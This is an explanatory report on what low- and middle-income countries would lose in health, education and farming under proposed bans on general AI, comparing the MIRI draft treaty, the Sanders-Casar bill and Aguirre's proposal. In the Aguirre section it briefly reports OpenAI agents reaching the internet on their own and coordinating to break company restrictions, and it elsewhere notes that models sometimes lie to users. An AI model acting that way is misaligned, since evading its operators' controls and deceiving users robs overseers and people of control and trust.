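# What poorer countries would lose in health and development under a ban on general AI

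## The question and how such a loss is estimated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human judgement, such as reading an X-ray or answering a question in plain language. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban the most general forms of AI because they fear that such systems could escape human control or help someone kill vast numbers of people. Their proposals usually leave specialised AI legal. Under such a ban, people would lose whatever the prohibited systems would have done for them. Much of that loss could fall on low- and middle-income countries ("poorer countries"), which are those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. These countries are home to 6.8 billion people, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a study of what AI means for them.

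General AI is a single system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that can do many kinds of cognitive work. Both run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, and the same model can draft a letter, explain fractions to a child and suggest causes for a fever. The term also covers future systems that would match or exceed people at most such work. Narrow AI does one kind of task. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnoses crop disease from a leaf. Cough Against TB, built by the organisation Wadhwani AI with India's Central Tuberculosis Division, screens people for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough.

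Supporters of a ban target general AI because a system that can write software, make plans and reason about biology can do so for harmful ends as well as good ones, and because developers have no dependable way to check what aims it will pursue. A tool that only screens coughs for disease lacks that range, however accurate it becomes. Opponents doubt the danger or trust safeguards, and some add that a ban would seriously harm the world's poor. Examining that last claim requires numerical estimates of the harm, but it doesn't require settling the argument about danger.

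### Why poorer countries might pay a different price

The argument that poorer countries would lose more starts with their shortage of doctors, teachers and farm advisers, which can take generations to fix through training. World Bank economists therefore see AI's main promise in giving expert knowledge to people who have no expert to ask. Under a ban, a patient in Paris who lost a chatbot would still have a doctor, but a patient in a remote village might not. Poorer countries also have a smaller share of jobs at risk from AI. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts 4.5% of their jobs at risk of automation by generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code), compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%.

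Other facts suggest a smaller loss. AI tools are useless without complements such as electricity, drugs, credit or trained staff, which poorer countries are short of. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access. In *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities expect AI to help most against disease, poor harvests and bad weather. But they warn that it could also make surveillance cheap for authoritarian governments and erode the low-wage manufacturing through which many countries grew richer, and that these harms could outweigh the gains. If they are right, a ban would spare poorer countries some damage and, in certain fields, leave them better off overall.

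Poorer countries would also have little say in a ban, since a handful of governments could in effect decide for everyone. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, control the most advanced systems, and the 24 poorest economies hold less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, as Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports.

### Where these countries stand now

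The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) describes how the bank sorts 218 economies each July by gross national income per person. Until the July 2026 update, the bank set the high-income threshold at $13,935 a year. The group below that threshold is broad, so its averages hide many differences between countries. It includes Viet Nam, whose exports grew by more than 15% in both 2024 and 2025, and Togo, which left the low-income category only this year, largely because a census lowered its population figure.

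According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024. High-income countries had 10% of the world's births and 1% of these deaths, while low-income countries had 17% of the births and 31% of the deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa alone accounted for 58%, and its death rate in 2023 was 69 per 1,000 live births, according to Global Issues' *Decades of progress in reducing child deaths and stillbirths at risk* (2025). WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) notes that cheap, proven care could have prevented most of the deaths. This suggests that missing knowledge is often not the obstacle, which matters for any estimate of what AI could add.

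Doctors are scarcest where child mortality is highest. The GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators estimated in *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (2026) that sub-Saharan Africa had 0.29 doctors per 1,000 people in 2023 and South Asia 1.0, against 3.65 in high-income countries. They estimated that the world had 7.1 million fewer doctors than it needed to meet a moderate standard of health coverage. Villages have fewer doctors per person than these averages because medical staff cluster in cities, according to Our World in Data's notes on physician numbers.

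The World Bank's *Literacy Makes Sense* estimates that in 2022, 70% of children in late primary school in poorer countries could not read and understand a simple story, up from 57% before the pandemic. For sub-Saharan Africa, the bank's 2026 report puts the share of ten-year-olds unable to read a simple text at 89%. Learning data can be years out of date, though. The latest global reading estimate in the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 4* (2026) is from 2019.

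In June, the World Bank (2026) forecast that developing economies would grow by 3.6% in 2026, down from 4.4% in 2025, and by 4.2% in 2027. Growth is fastest in South Asia, at 6.3%, and is 4.0% in sub-Saharan Africa. On the bank's figures, by 2028 developing economies other than China and India will, as a group, have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap in income per person with advanced economies.

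### A loss is a difference between two futures

The loss from a ban would be a forgone gain, the difference between what people would have without the ban and what they would have under it. Both outcomes lie in the future and at most one will happen, so nobody can observe the difference directly.

UN statisticians already make comparisons of this kind. If current trends continue, 27.3 million children will die before their fifth birthday between now and 2030. If every country met the UN target of at most 25 deaths per 1,000 live births, the number would be 19.1 million. Missing the target would therefore mean 8.2 million more deaths, which is the difference between two projections, not a change from today's death toll. UNICEF's *Looking ahead* explains that statisticians project the trend by fitting a curve to each country's survey and register data and extending it forward. Only about 60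 countries have registers that record all births and deaths, so even the starting point is partly an estimate.

The loss from a ban is the difference between conditions under the ban and conditions in the same year with general AI. Today's conditions are the wrong baseline because they would change under a ban too. Since 2015 the under-five death rate has fallen by 1.5% a year, and ten more years at that pace would lower it by about 14% without any help from AI. Someone who uses 2026 as the baseline will wrongly credit AI with that 14% when looking at an AI-rich 2036, or will see healthier children in 2036 under a ban and wrongly conclude that the ban did no harm.

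In other fields, comparing with today's conditions can instead understate what AI would add. Two-thirds of low- and middle-income countries saw nutrition, learning or workforce skills decline over the past 15 years, according to the World Bank's *Current Deficits in Nutrition, Learning, and On-the-Job Skills* (2026). Where learning would otherwise keep declining, an AI tutor that only held results steady would show no gain over today's results but a large gain over future results without it.

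The estimate also assumes that the feared catastrophe would not happen without a ban. The forgone gains are therefore what poorer countries would lose if the ban turned out to be unnecessary. If the ban did prevent a catastrophe, people in poorer countries would benefit too, and weighing that benefit requires a separate estimate of how likely the catastrophe was.

### The formula

For one field, such as farming, and one year:

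**loss = gain at full use × share of people reached × (1 − retained share)**

Adding up the years of the ban, and giving later years less weight, yields the total:

**total loss = Σ Gₜ × sₜ × (1 − rₜ) ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ**

Here *t* is the number of years since the ban began, starting at 0. *G* is the gain, *s* is the share reached, *r* is the retained share, and *d* is the discount rate.

The gain at full use is what people would gain in that year if everyone who could benefit from general AI used it, compared with having no AI for that purpose. It is measured in dollars for income, in test scores or years of learning for school, and usually in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) for health. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Dying at 40 instead of living in good health to 80 counts as 40 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that researchers rate as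 a 20% loss of health counts as two. A treatment's gain is the number of DALYs it averts.

The share of people reached is the fraction of those potential users who would benefit from using general AI in that year if it were not banned. It excludes phone owners who could not benefit, such as a patient whose clinic has no drugs or a farmer who cannot read the advice. The share normally starts low and rises, so a ban causes smaller losses in its early years than later.

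The retained share is the fraction of the gain from general AI that permitted tools would still deliver. It ranges from 0, where the ban eliminates the whole gain, to 1, where nothing is lost. It depends on reach as well as quality, so a narrow X-ray reader that is as accurate as a general model but runs in only half as many clinics has a retained share of 0.5. It also depends on whether a ban leaves today's general models in use or withdraws them. People who think a ban would do little harm tend to assume a high retained share. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives them some support, because it traces the gains already visible in public services largely to predictive AI, which forecasts or scores and is mostly narrow.

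Discounting gives a later loss less weight than an equal loss now. Economists discount money because a dollar today can earn a return. Discounting health is contested, because a healthy year in 2050 is worth as much to the person living it as one in 2027. At 3%, a common annual rate in health economics, a loss ten years away counts for 74% of its size and one thirty years away for 41%.

In this invented case, a country bans general AI for three years. Full use in its clinics would have averted 100,000 DALYs a year, use would have spread from 10% to 30% of patients, and narrow tools retain 40% of the gain.

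| Year (*t*) | Gain at full use (DALYs) | Share reached | 1 − retained share | Loss | Loss discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 12,000 | 11,650 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 18,000 | 16,967 |
| Total | | | | 36,000 | 34,617 |

Discounting barely changes the estimate over so short a ban, but the other factors change it a great deal. Raising the retained share from 40% to 80% cuts the loss by two-thirds, to about 11,500 DALYs. If the share reached stays at 10% throughout, the loss falls by half. Errors also multiply, so if the gain, the share reached and the part not retained could each be half or double its central value, the loss could be anywhere from an eighth of the central estimate to eight times it, although all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once.

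The formula leaves out losses after the last year in the sum. Some loss continues beyond that year because, when a ban lifts, people do not immediately reach the level of use they would have had without it.

### How much weight each number can bear

In a randomised trial, researchers let chance decide who gets a tool and then compare the groups, so any difference comes from the tool or from luck. The World Bank reports that in a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS knew more and sought care more often. This is good evidence about one tool in one country, but neither outcome measures deaths prevented. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The largest gains that enthusiasts expect would come from systems that do not exist yet, so researchers cannot run trials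 to estimate them.

Researchers report a trial result with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. They compute a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. If a tool appears to cut deaths by 10%, with an interval running from a 22% cut to a 2% rise, the data are consistent with both a large benefit and no benefit. The interval allows only for chance, so it would not be wider if the trial clinics had better staff than clinics elsewhere.

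Model projections, such as the 27.3 million child deaths and the World Bank's growth forecast, use equations to combine data with assumptions. They can change greatly if an assumption is wrong. For example, the World Bank expects the world economy to grow by 2.5% in 2026, but by only 1.3% if disruption to energy supplies is worse than assumed and causes serious financial stress.

An expert guess is an informed person's judgement, made without a trial or an explicit model, and it may be the only kind of estimate available for systems that nobody has built. The World Bank's claim that AI could let countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century is best read as an expert guess, since its economists acknowledge that definitive evidence of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find.

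Most estimates of the loss mix these grades, and the result is only as reliable as the weakest one. Even if researchers have measured a clinic tool's benefit to within a few percent, their estimate of the loss becomes a guess once they multiply that benefit by a guessed retained share.

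## What a ban would prohibit and which tools would remain

How much poorer countries would lose depends first on the ban's wording. A chatbot that a Kenyan clinic uses today would stay legal under some proposals and might become illegal under others. Three proposals cover most of the range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty in November 2025. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a narrower ban in a March 2025 essay. All three aim to prevent superintelligence, AI that would outdo people at most or all mental work.

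Proposed bans differ most in what would happen to existing models. A freeze would ban training more capable general AI but leave existing models in use. A withdrawal would also take existing general models out of use, leaving only narrow AI. A nurse who uses a chatbot today would keep it under a freeze but never get a better one, and would lose it under a withdrawal.

### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a main limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need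 neither.

The limit is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10²⁴, both at least four times the limit. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. The limit applies only to new training, so people could keep using all of these models.

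Capabilities would still rise under a fixed compute ceiling, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could now match DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with about 5×10²³ FLOP, half the ceiling. After five more years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes about 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research on methods that would make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train.

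The research limits extend to faster and more efficient AI chips. Many potential users in poorer countries need AI that costs less or runs without an internet connection, and efficiency research helps to provide it. A freeze would stop new abilities from arriving and also slow the fall in the price of existing ones.

The draft would also require owners of computing clusters larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to move them to monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Monitored sites could still run existing models, and inspectors would check that nobody used the chips for prohibited training. The poorest countries have few clusters that large today, but their governments would need the coalition's approval to buy advanced chips for new ones.

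Narrow AI would stay legal. MIRI lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the permitted uses, and the coalition's technical body could authorise specialised training runs for medical purposes. Developers could also adapt general models, because the draft permits up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training, which is further training that changes how a finished model behaves or teaches it a subject. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, processed. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of Swahili medical text would therefore take about 4×10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than a two-hundredth of the limit and too small to require monitoring. So a health ministry could keep adapting today's models to local languages and treatment guidelines.

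### The Sanders-Casar bill

The bill's definition of superintelligence has already changed once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September 2026, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and to systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. They introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's definition as a system that beats people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that only equals people would no longer meet the first of these tests.

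The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate clause would temporarily pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is ten times MIRI's ceiling, so developers could still train new models the size of DeepSeek-R1. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines "advanced" AI as systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket.

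A clause on "precursor" traits could prohibit much more than the pause. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines such a trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The six include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

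The dispute is over whether these traits describe models already on sale. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that they do. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who stated in their September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Scher and colleagues, who favour a ban, note that current models sometimes lie to their users, which is evidence on a different trait. On the other side, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs from AI.

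Both accounts could be right, because a law can ban the strongest general models and still allow crop-disease apps, X-ray readers and weaker chatbots. That is the most natural reading of the clauses that Reason quotes. Older models that cannot do AI research or break into computers would lack two of the traits, though they might still have the one about deception. Companies might also withdraw models whose status was unclear, because the penalties run to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. According to the sponsors' September summary, the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some models could return.

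The bill is not law, so no regulator or court has had to choose between these readings. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Aguirre's proposal

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes prohibiting only AI that combines high autonomy (acting without human supervision), broad generality and high intelligence, at levels that match or exceed the most capable people. A system that lacks any one of these properties counts as "Tool AI" and stays legal. For example, a tutor that can explain any school subject, but only when a pupil asks, is general and capable but not autonomous. Developers could keep improving such a tutor, but could not build an AI scientist that runs a drug programme for months by itself. Aguirre argues that tools could still provide the benefits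 people want from such autonomous systems.

In March 2025, Aguirre judged that existing systems lacked the full combination and that autonomy lagged. Autonomy has advanced since then. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked out how to reach the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, an episode that became public in July 2026. Some current models may therefore be much closer to the full combination when they run as agents than when they answer questions in a chat window. A regulator could limit how people run a model instead of banning it.

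Aguirre also wants hard caps on the compute used to train and to run AI. The cap on running AI is meant to stop systems from operating too fast or becoming too powerful. It would have little effect on a single pupil using an AI tutor, because answering one pupil's questions takes little computing.

### Freeze or withdrawal

The MIRI draft is a freeze. Aguirre's proposal is looser, because general models could keep improving if they did not also become highly autonomous. The Sanders-Casar bill would freeze the largest models during its pause and, if courts read the precursor clause literally, withdraw the strongest ones. None of the three clearly requires withdrawing every general model, so the loss under a full withdrawal is best treated as an upper limit, not the expected result of any current proposal.

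If governments waited too long, however, a freeze could also require withdrawing models already in use. Scher and colleagues at MIRI argued in 2025 that training must stop before anyone builds a dangerous model, since otherwise governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. They would apply the same reasoning to AI that can do a substantial part of AI research. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Negotiators who accepted MIRI's reasoning today might therefore restrict the newest models and leave only older ones in general use.

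### Which tools would survive

The table shows how the two kinds of ban would affect eight tools that people in poorer countries use or have tried. "Withdrawal" here means withdrawing every general model.

| Tool | What it does | Underlying AI | Under a freeze | Under a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru (East Africa) | Diagnoses crop disease from a leaf | Narrow | Stays, can improve | Stays, can improve |
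| Cough Against TB (India) | Screens for tuberculosis by sound | Narrow | Stays, can improve | Stays, can improve |
| qXR (India and elsewhere) | Looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays | Narrow | Stays, can improve | Stays, can improve |
| AI monsoon forecasts (India) | Predict when the rains will begin | Narrow | Stay, can improve | Stay, can improve |
| PROMPTS (Kenya) | Answers mothers' questions by text message | General, adapted from Meta's Llama | Stays near today's quality | Ends in this form |
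| AI Consult (Kenya) | Checks clinicians' decisions during visits | General, from OpenAI | Stays near today's quality | Ends |
| Farmer.Chat (India, Kenya and elsewhere) | Answers farmers' questions in local languages | General, large language models | Stays near today's quality | Ends |
| Microsoft Copilot as a tutor (Nigeria) | Helps pupils practise English | General, GPT-4 | Stays near today's quality | Ends |

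A ban would end the tools that hold a conversation. Conversation lets one system handle questions its designers did not foresee, which is hard to do with a model that does only one kind of task. Some services could continue in a reduced form. For example, a text-message service for mothers could go back to sorting questions into categories and sending answers nurses had written in advance.

Whether a tool counts as narrow can depend on whether a regulator looks at its purpose or at the model inside it. PROMPTS has a narrow purpose, but it runs on a general model with extra training and instructions. A regulator who looked at purpose would probably permit it. The September wording of the Sanders-Casar bill suggests that a regulator would instead look at the model if it is highly capable, since someone can often remove such instructions and "easily" recover the model's general abilities. In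 poorer countries, this choice could determine whether most chatbots in health, farming and education are allowed.

A withdrawal would also do some harm to narrow tools. Programmers use general AI to write software, and a small team building a crop app in Nairobi would work more slowly without it. Some narrow tools also reach people through general ones. A rain forecast is more useful to a farmer who can ask a chatbot what it means for planting maize. Without the chatbot, that farmer would have to rely on a fixed message or a human adviser.

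### What existing trials can measure

Most trials of general AI in poorer countries compare people who have a chatbot with people who do not. These trials therefore provide direct evidence of what people would lose under a withdrawal, once researchers subtract the benefits that narrow tools could still deliver. Under a freeze, people would keep their current chatbots but miss out on later improvements, and no trial can measure that loss.

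Suppose that in some district, today's general AI would avert 100 DALYs a year, while narrow tools alone would avert 40. Without a ban, better general models would raise the 100 to 150 within five years. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the tools reach everyone who could benefit and that the narrow tools do not improve.

| | Averted without a ban | Loss under a freeze | Loss under a withdrawal |
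|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| After five years | 150 | 50 | 110 |

The 100 could come from a good trial and the 40 from a second one. The 150 can only be a projection or a guess, but the whole loss under the freeze depends on it. By the formula, the retained share after five years is 100/150, or 67%, under the freeze and 40/150, or 27%, under the withdrawal.

Researchers can somewhat improve their estimates of what future models would add by testing an older and a newer model in the same clinics. The difference in results shows what one round of progress added. Projecting that gain forward assumes that later rounds will help as much. They may add almost nothing in a clinic where the main obstacle is a lack of drugs, or they may add more if future models can do useful work that no current model can.

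People who cite chatbot trials against a freeze are therefore using evidence about a different policy. In part of its case against the Sanders-Casar bill, the think tank ITIF (2026) instead argues that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs. Delaying those breakthroughs would count as a loss under a freeze, but ITIF's claim is a forecast that no trial supports.

A freeze would also allow existing models to spread. A district that would have installed its first medical chatbot in 2031 could still install today's version then. It would lose only the advantages a 2031 model would have had over today's, including any lower price.

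### How long the ban would last

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Their suggested conditions for ending the halt include a research field with years of success in controlling AI systems, and strong protection against misuse. Under the draft, member states would hold a review conference every three years, but fundamental changes would need the consensus of an executive council that at first consists only of the United States and China. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but other members might then act to stop it from building superintelligence.

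The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The actual length of the pause would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and how easily companies could obtain charters. Aguirre also sets no end date, and would allow more powerful systems only after people had developed the science and institutions to manage them.

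Duration matters more for a freeze than for a withdrawal. If the annual loss under a freeze starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year, the total loss over 20 years is 19 times the total over five, or about 14 times with a 3% discount rate. If the annual loss under a withdrawal stays constant, the total over 20 years is four times the total over five, before discounting. Real losses would not follow such regular paths, but poorer countries would probably lose little under a short freeze and could lose a great deal under a long one.

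### National and global bans

A national ban can affect people in other countries. AI Consult depends on an OpenAI model, so if US law forced OpenAI to withdraw that model, Kenyan clinics would lose it. The Sanders-Casar bill's prohibition on funding might also force American foundations, which pay for many AI projects in poorer countries, to stop supporting any that used a banned model.

Suppliers elsewhere could fill part of the gap. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Poorer countries could then buy Chinese models that kept improving, so a US-only freeze would cause them a delay more than a permanent loss. A US-only withdrawal would be more disruptive at first, because clinics and schools would have to rebuild their tools around a different model and test them again in local languages.

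Among people who worry about superintelligence, the main objection to a national ban is also that others could catch up quickly. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill's sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain, is also working with legislators in other countries on similar legislation.

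The MIRI draft would close off the alternative suppliers. Scher and colleagues expect that even a joint US-Chinese halt would fail within a couple of years unless it covered the rest of the world. Countries that refused to join could face export controls on AI chips, and sanctions if they tried to develop prohibited systems. Those controls could also hurt narrow AI, which uses the same chips. Countries that joined might gain better access to computing for permitted uses, which could offset a little of the loss where computing is now scarce.

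### Models that people have already downloaded

Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and Meta's Llama models, have parameters that anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Once someone in Lagos or Dhaka has a copy on their computer, the company that released the model cannot switch it off, as it could a model running on its own servers.

A ministry or a large hospital could afford to run a copy of an open-weight model. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single chip of the H100 class, and the price that Scher and colleagues give for 16 of these chips works out to about $31,000 each. A server with one such chip could handle requests from many clinics, and it would be far too small to need monitoring under the MIRI draft. Open weights thus make a freeze easier to live with, because users could keep the level of ability they had when the ban began even if a foreign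 supplier closed down or raised its prices.

Under a withdrawal, downloaded copies would raise the retained share, but probably by less than their abilities suggest. Individuals and small firms could keep using them quietly, especially where governments did not enforce the ban. Public hospitals, schools and aid agencies are best placed to bring a tool to millions of people, but they would be much less willing to run illegal software. Websites that distribute models would also have to remove them, so countries that had not yet made copies would find it harder to get them. Existing copies would become outdated as treatment guidelines and crop diseases changed, unless local engineers kept supplying them with new information.

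## How fast poorer countries would take up general AI without a ban

How much poorer countries would lose under a ban depends on how fast they would have taken up general AI without one. They would lose little during a ten-year ban if general AI would otherwise have needed thirty years to reach most of their patients and farmers, but a great deal if it would have reached most of them by 2031.

The World Bank expects AI to spread quickly to poorer countries. It estimates that lower-income countries widely adopted the steam engine about 80 years after high-income countries began to use it. The delay fell to about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, half came from middle-income countries.

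This comparison overstates how fast AI spreads. The delays for steam and electricity run until wide adoption, whereas the ChatGPT figure shows only where early visitors lived. ChatGPT could spread in months because the internet had already spread over the previous two decades, and people could try the website in a minute on a phone they already owned.

Half of the traffic also means much less use per person than in high-income countries, because about five-sixths of the world's people live in poorer ones. The bank reports that more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries. If the share was just over half, a person in a high-income country was nearly five times as likely to be a user as a person in a poorer country.

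### How many people use it now

By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These figures exclude people offline, so the gap across whole populations is wider.

Microsoft produces the broadest regular estimate of AI use, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft (2026) published the 2025 figures in the table. CoinGeek's *Global AI adoption climbs 1.5% in Q1 2026* (2026) quotes the figures for the first quarter of 2026, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives those for the second.

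| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South is widening in percentage points, as news reports stress, but use grew by about a quarter in both groups. At its current pace of roughly 2.8 points a year, the Global South would reach the Global North's present level in about four and a half years. Use also varies widely between countries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, while in many lower-income economies fewer than one in ten do.

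These are estimates, and they are weakest for the poorest countries. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) sets out the method, which starts from anonymous records of activity on Microsoft's own products and adjusts for how many people have a desktop computer and how much people in each country use phones instead. Where most people go online only by phone, the result depends heavily on the phone adjustment. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) adds that the data only partly cover Apple devices and that consolidated figures are lacking for Russia, Iran and China. The estimates also count someone who used AI once in three months the same as someone who uses it every day.

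Estimates of AI use in Kenya vary widely depending on how it is measured. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a survey in which 97.5% of online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world, and another major report that put use in Kenya at 8.7%. The survey left out people who are offline, but that could explain the whole difference only if about 9% of Kenyan adults were online, and the true share is far higher. People who answer online surveys are probably keener on technology than other internet users, and the lower figure may miss some use on phones.

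Usage records from one AI company, Anthropic, are more detailed but cover fewer people. Anthropic compares each country's share of the use of its AI, Claude, with the country's share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use. In its September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* analyses a later sample, from one week in November 2025. High-income countries averaged 2.02, about four times the figure for middle-income countries. It leaves out low-income countries because the sample held too few conversations from them.

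Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tends to have 0.7% higher use. By that rule, a country with a tenth of another's income would have about a fifth of its use. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed the company's data and found that the rule does not hold among middle-income countries, where most people in the developing world live. If Strauss is right, these countries need not grow richer before they use AI more.

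Claude is less popular than ChatGPT, and its users may be unusually technical. According to the World Bank, computing professionals account for 48% of Claude use in middle-income countries and teachers for 24%. Fan and Nguyen (2026) also draw on Claude records in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, and see limited spread of AI in developing economies beyond a small group of professionals.

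Schoolwork is the other large use. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) finds that schooling makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, and Anthropic (2026) finds coursework use highest where GDP per person is lowest. So few of today's users are likely to be farmers asking about maize or mothers asking about a fever. But Microsoft's and Anthropic's data would probably miss a mother who texts the Kenyan service PROMPTS from a basic phone.

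### Early arrival and shallow use

A technology can reach a country early and still be little used there decades later. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured arrival and depth of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. For example, they plotted the number of telephone lines relative to GDP over time. The curves for different countries have much the same shape, but some lie further to the right because telephones arrived later, and some lie lower because people used them less intensively once they had arrived. The size of the shift to the right is the adoption lag.

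Across all the technologies, the average lag between invention and arrival in a country was 42 years. The lag fell from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. The World Bank's figure for the internet is longer, at 20 years, because the bank counts until wide use in poorer countries, while Comin and Mestieri count until arrival and average over rich and poor countries.

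The lag before a new technology arrived fell faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones, so arrival dates converged, but intensity of use diverged. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones, and the gap was wider for newer technologies. Comin and Mestieri attribute the growth of the income gap in the twentieth century to this divergence in use.

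Extending their trend lines to a technology invented in 2022 gives a rough forecast for general AI. Non-Western countries would get it little more than a year later than Western ones, but would use it only about a fifth as intensively. This measure of intensity already adjusts for the smaller size of poorer economies, so the gap in use per person would be even wider. The forecast extrapolates a long way, since the newest technology in the data dates from 1983, and individual technologies scatter widely around the trend line for intensity. Still, the ChatGPT and Claude figures so far suggest the same pattern of early arrival and low use.

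### The argument from missing complements

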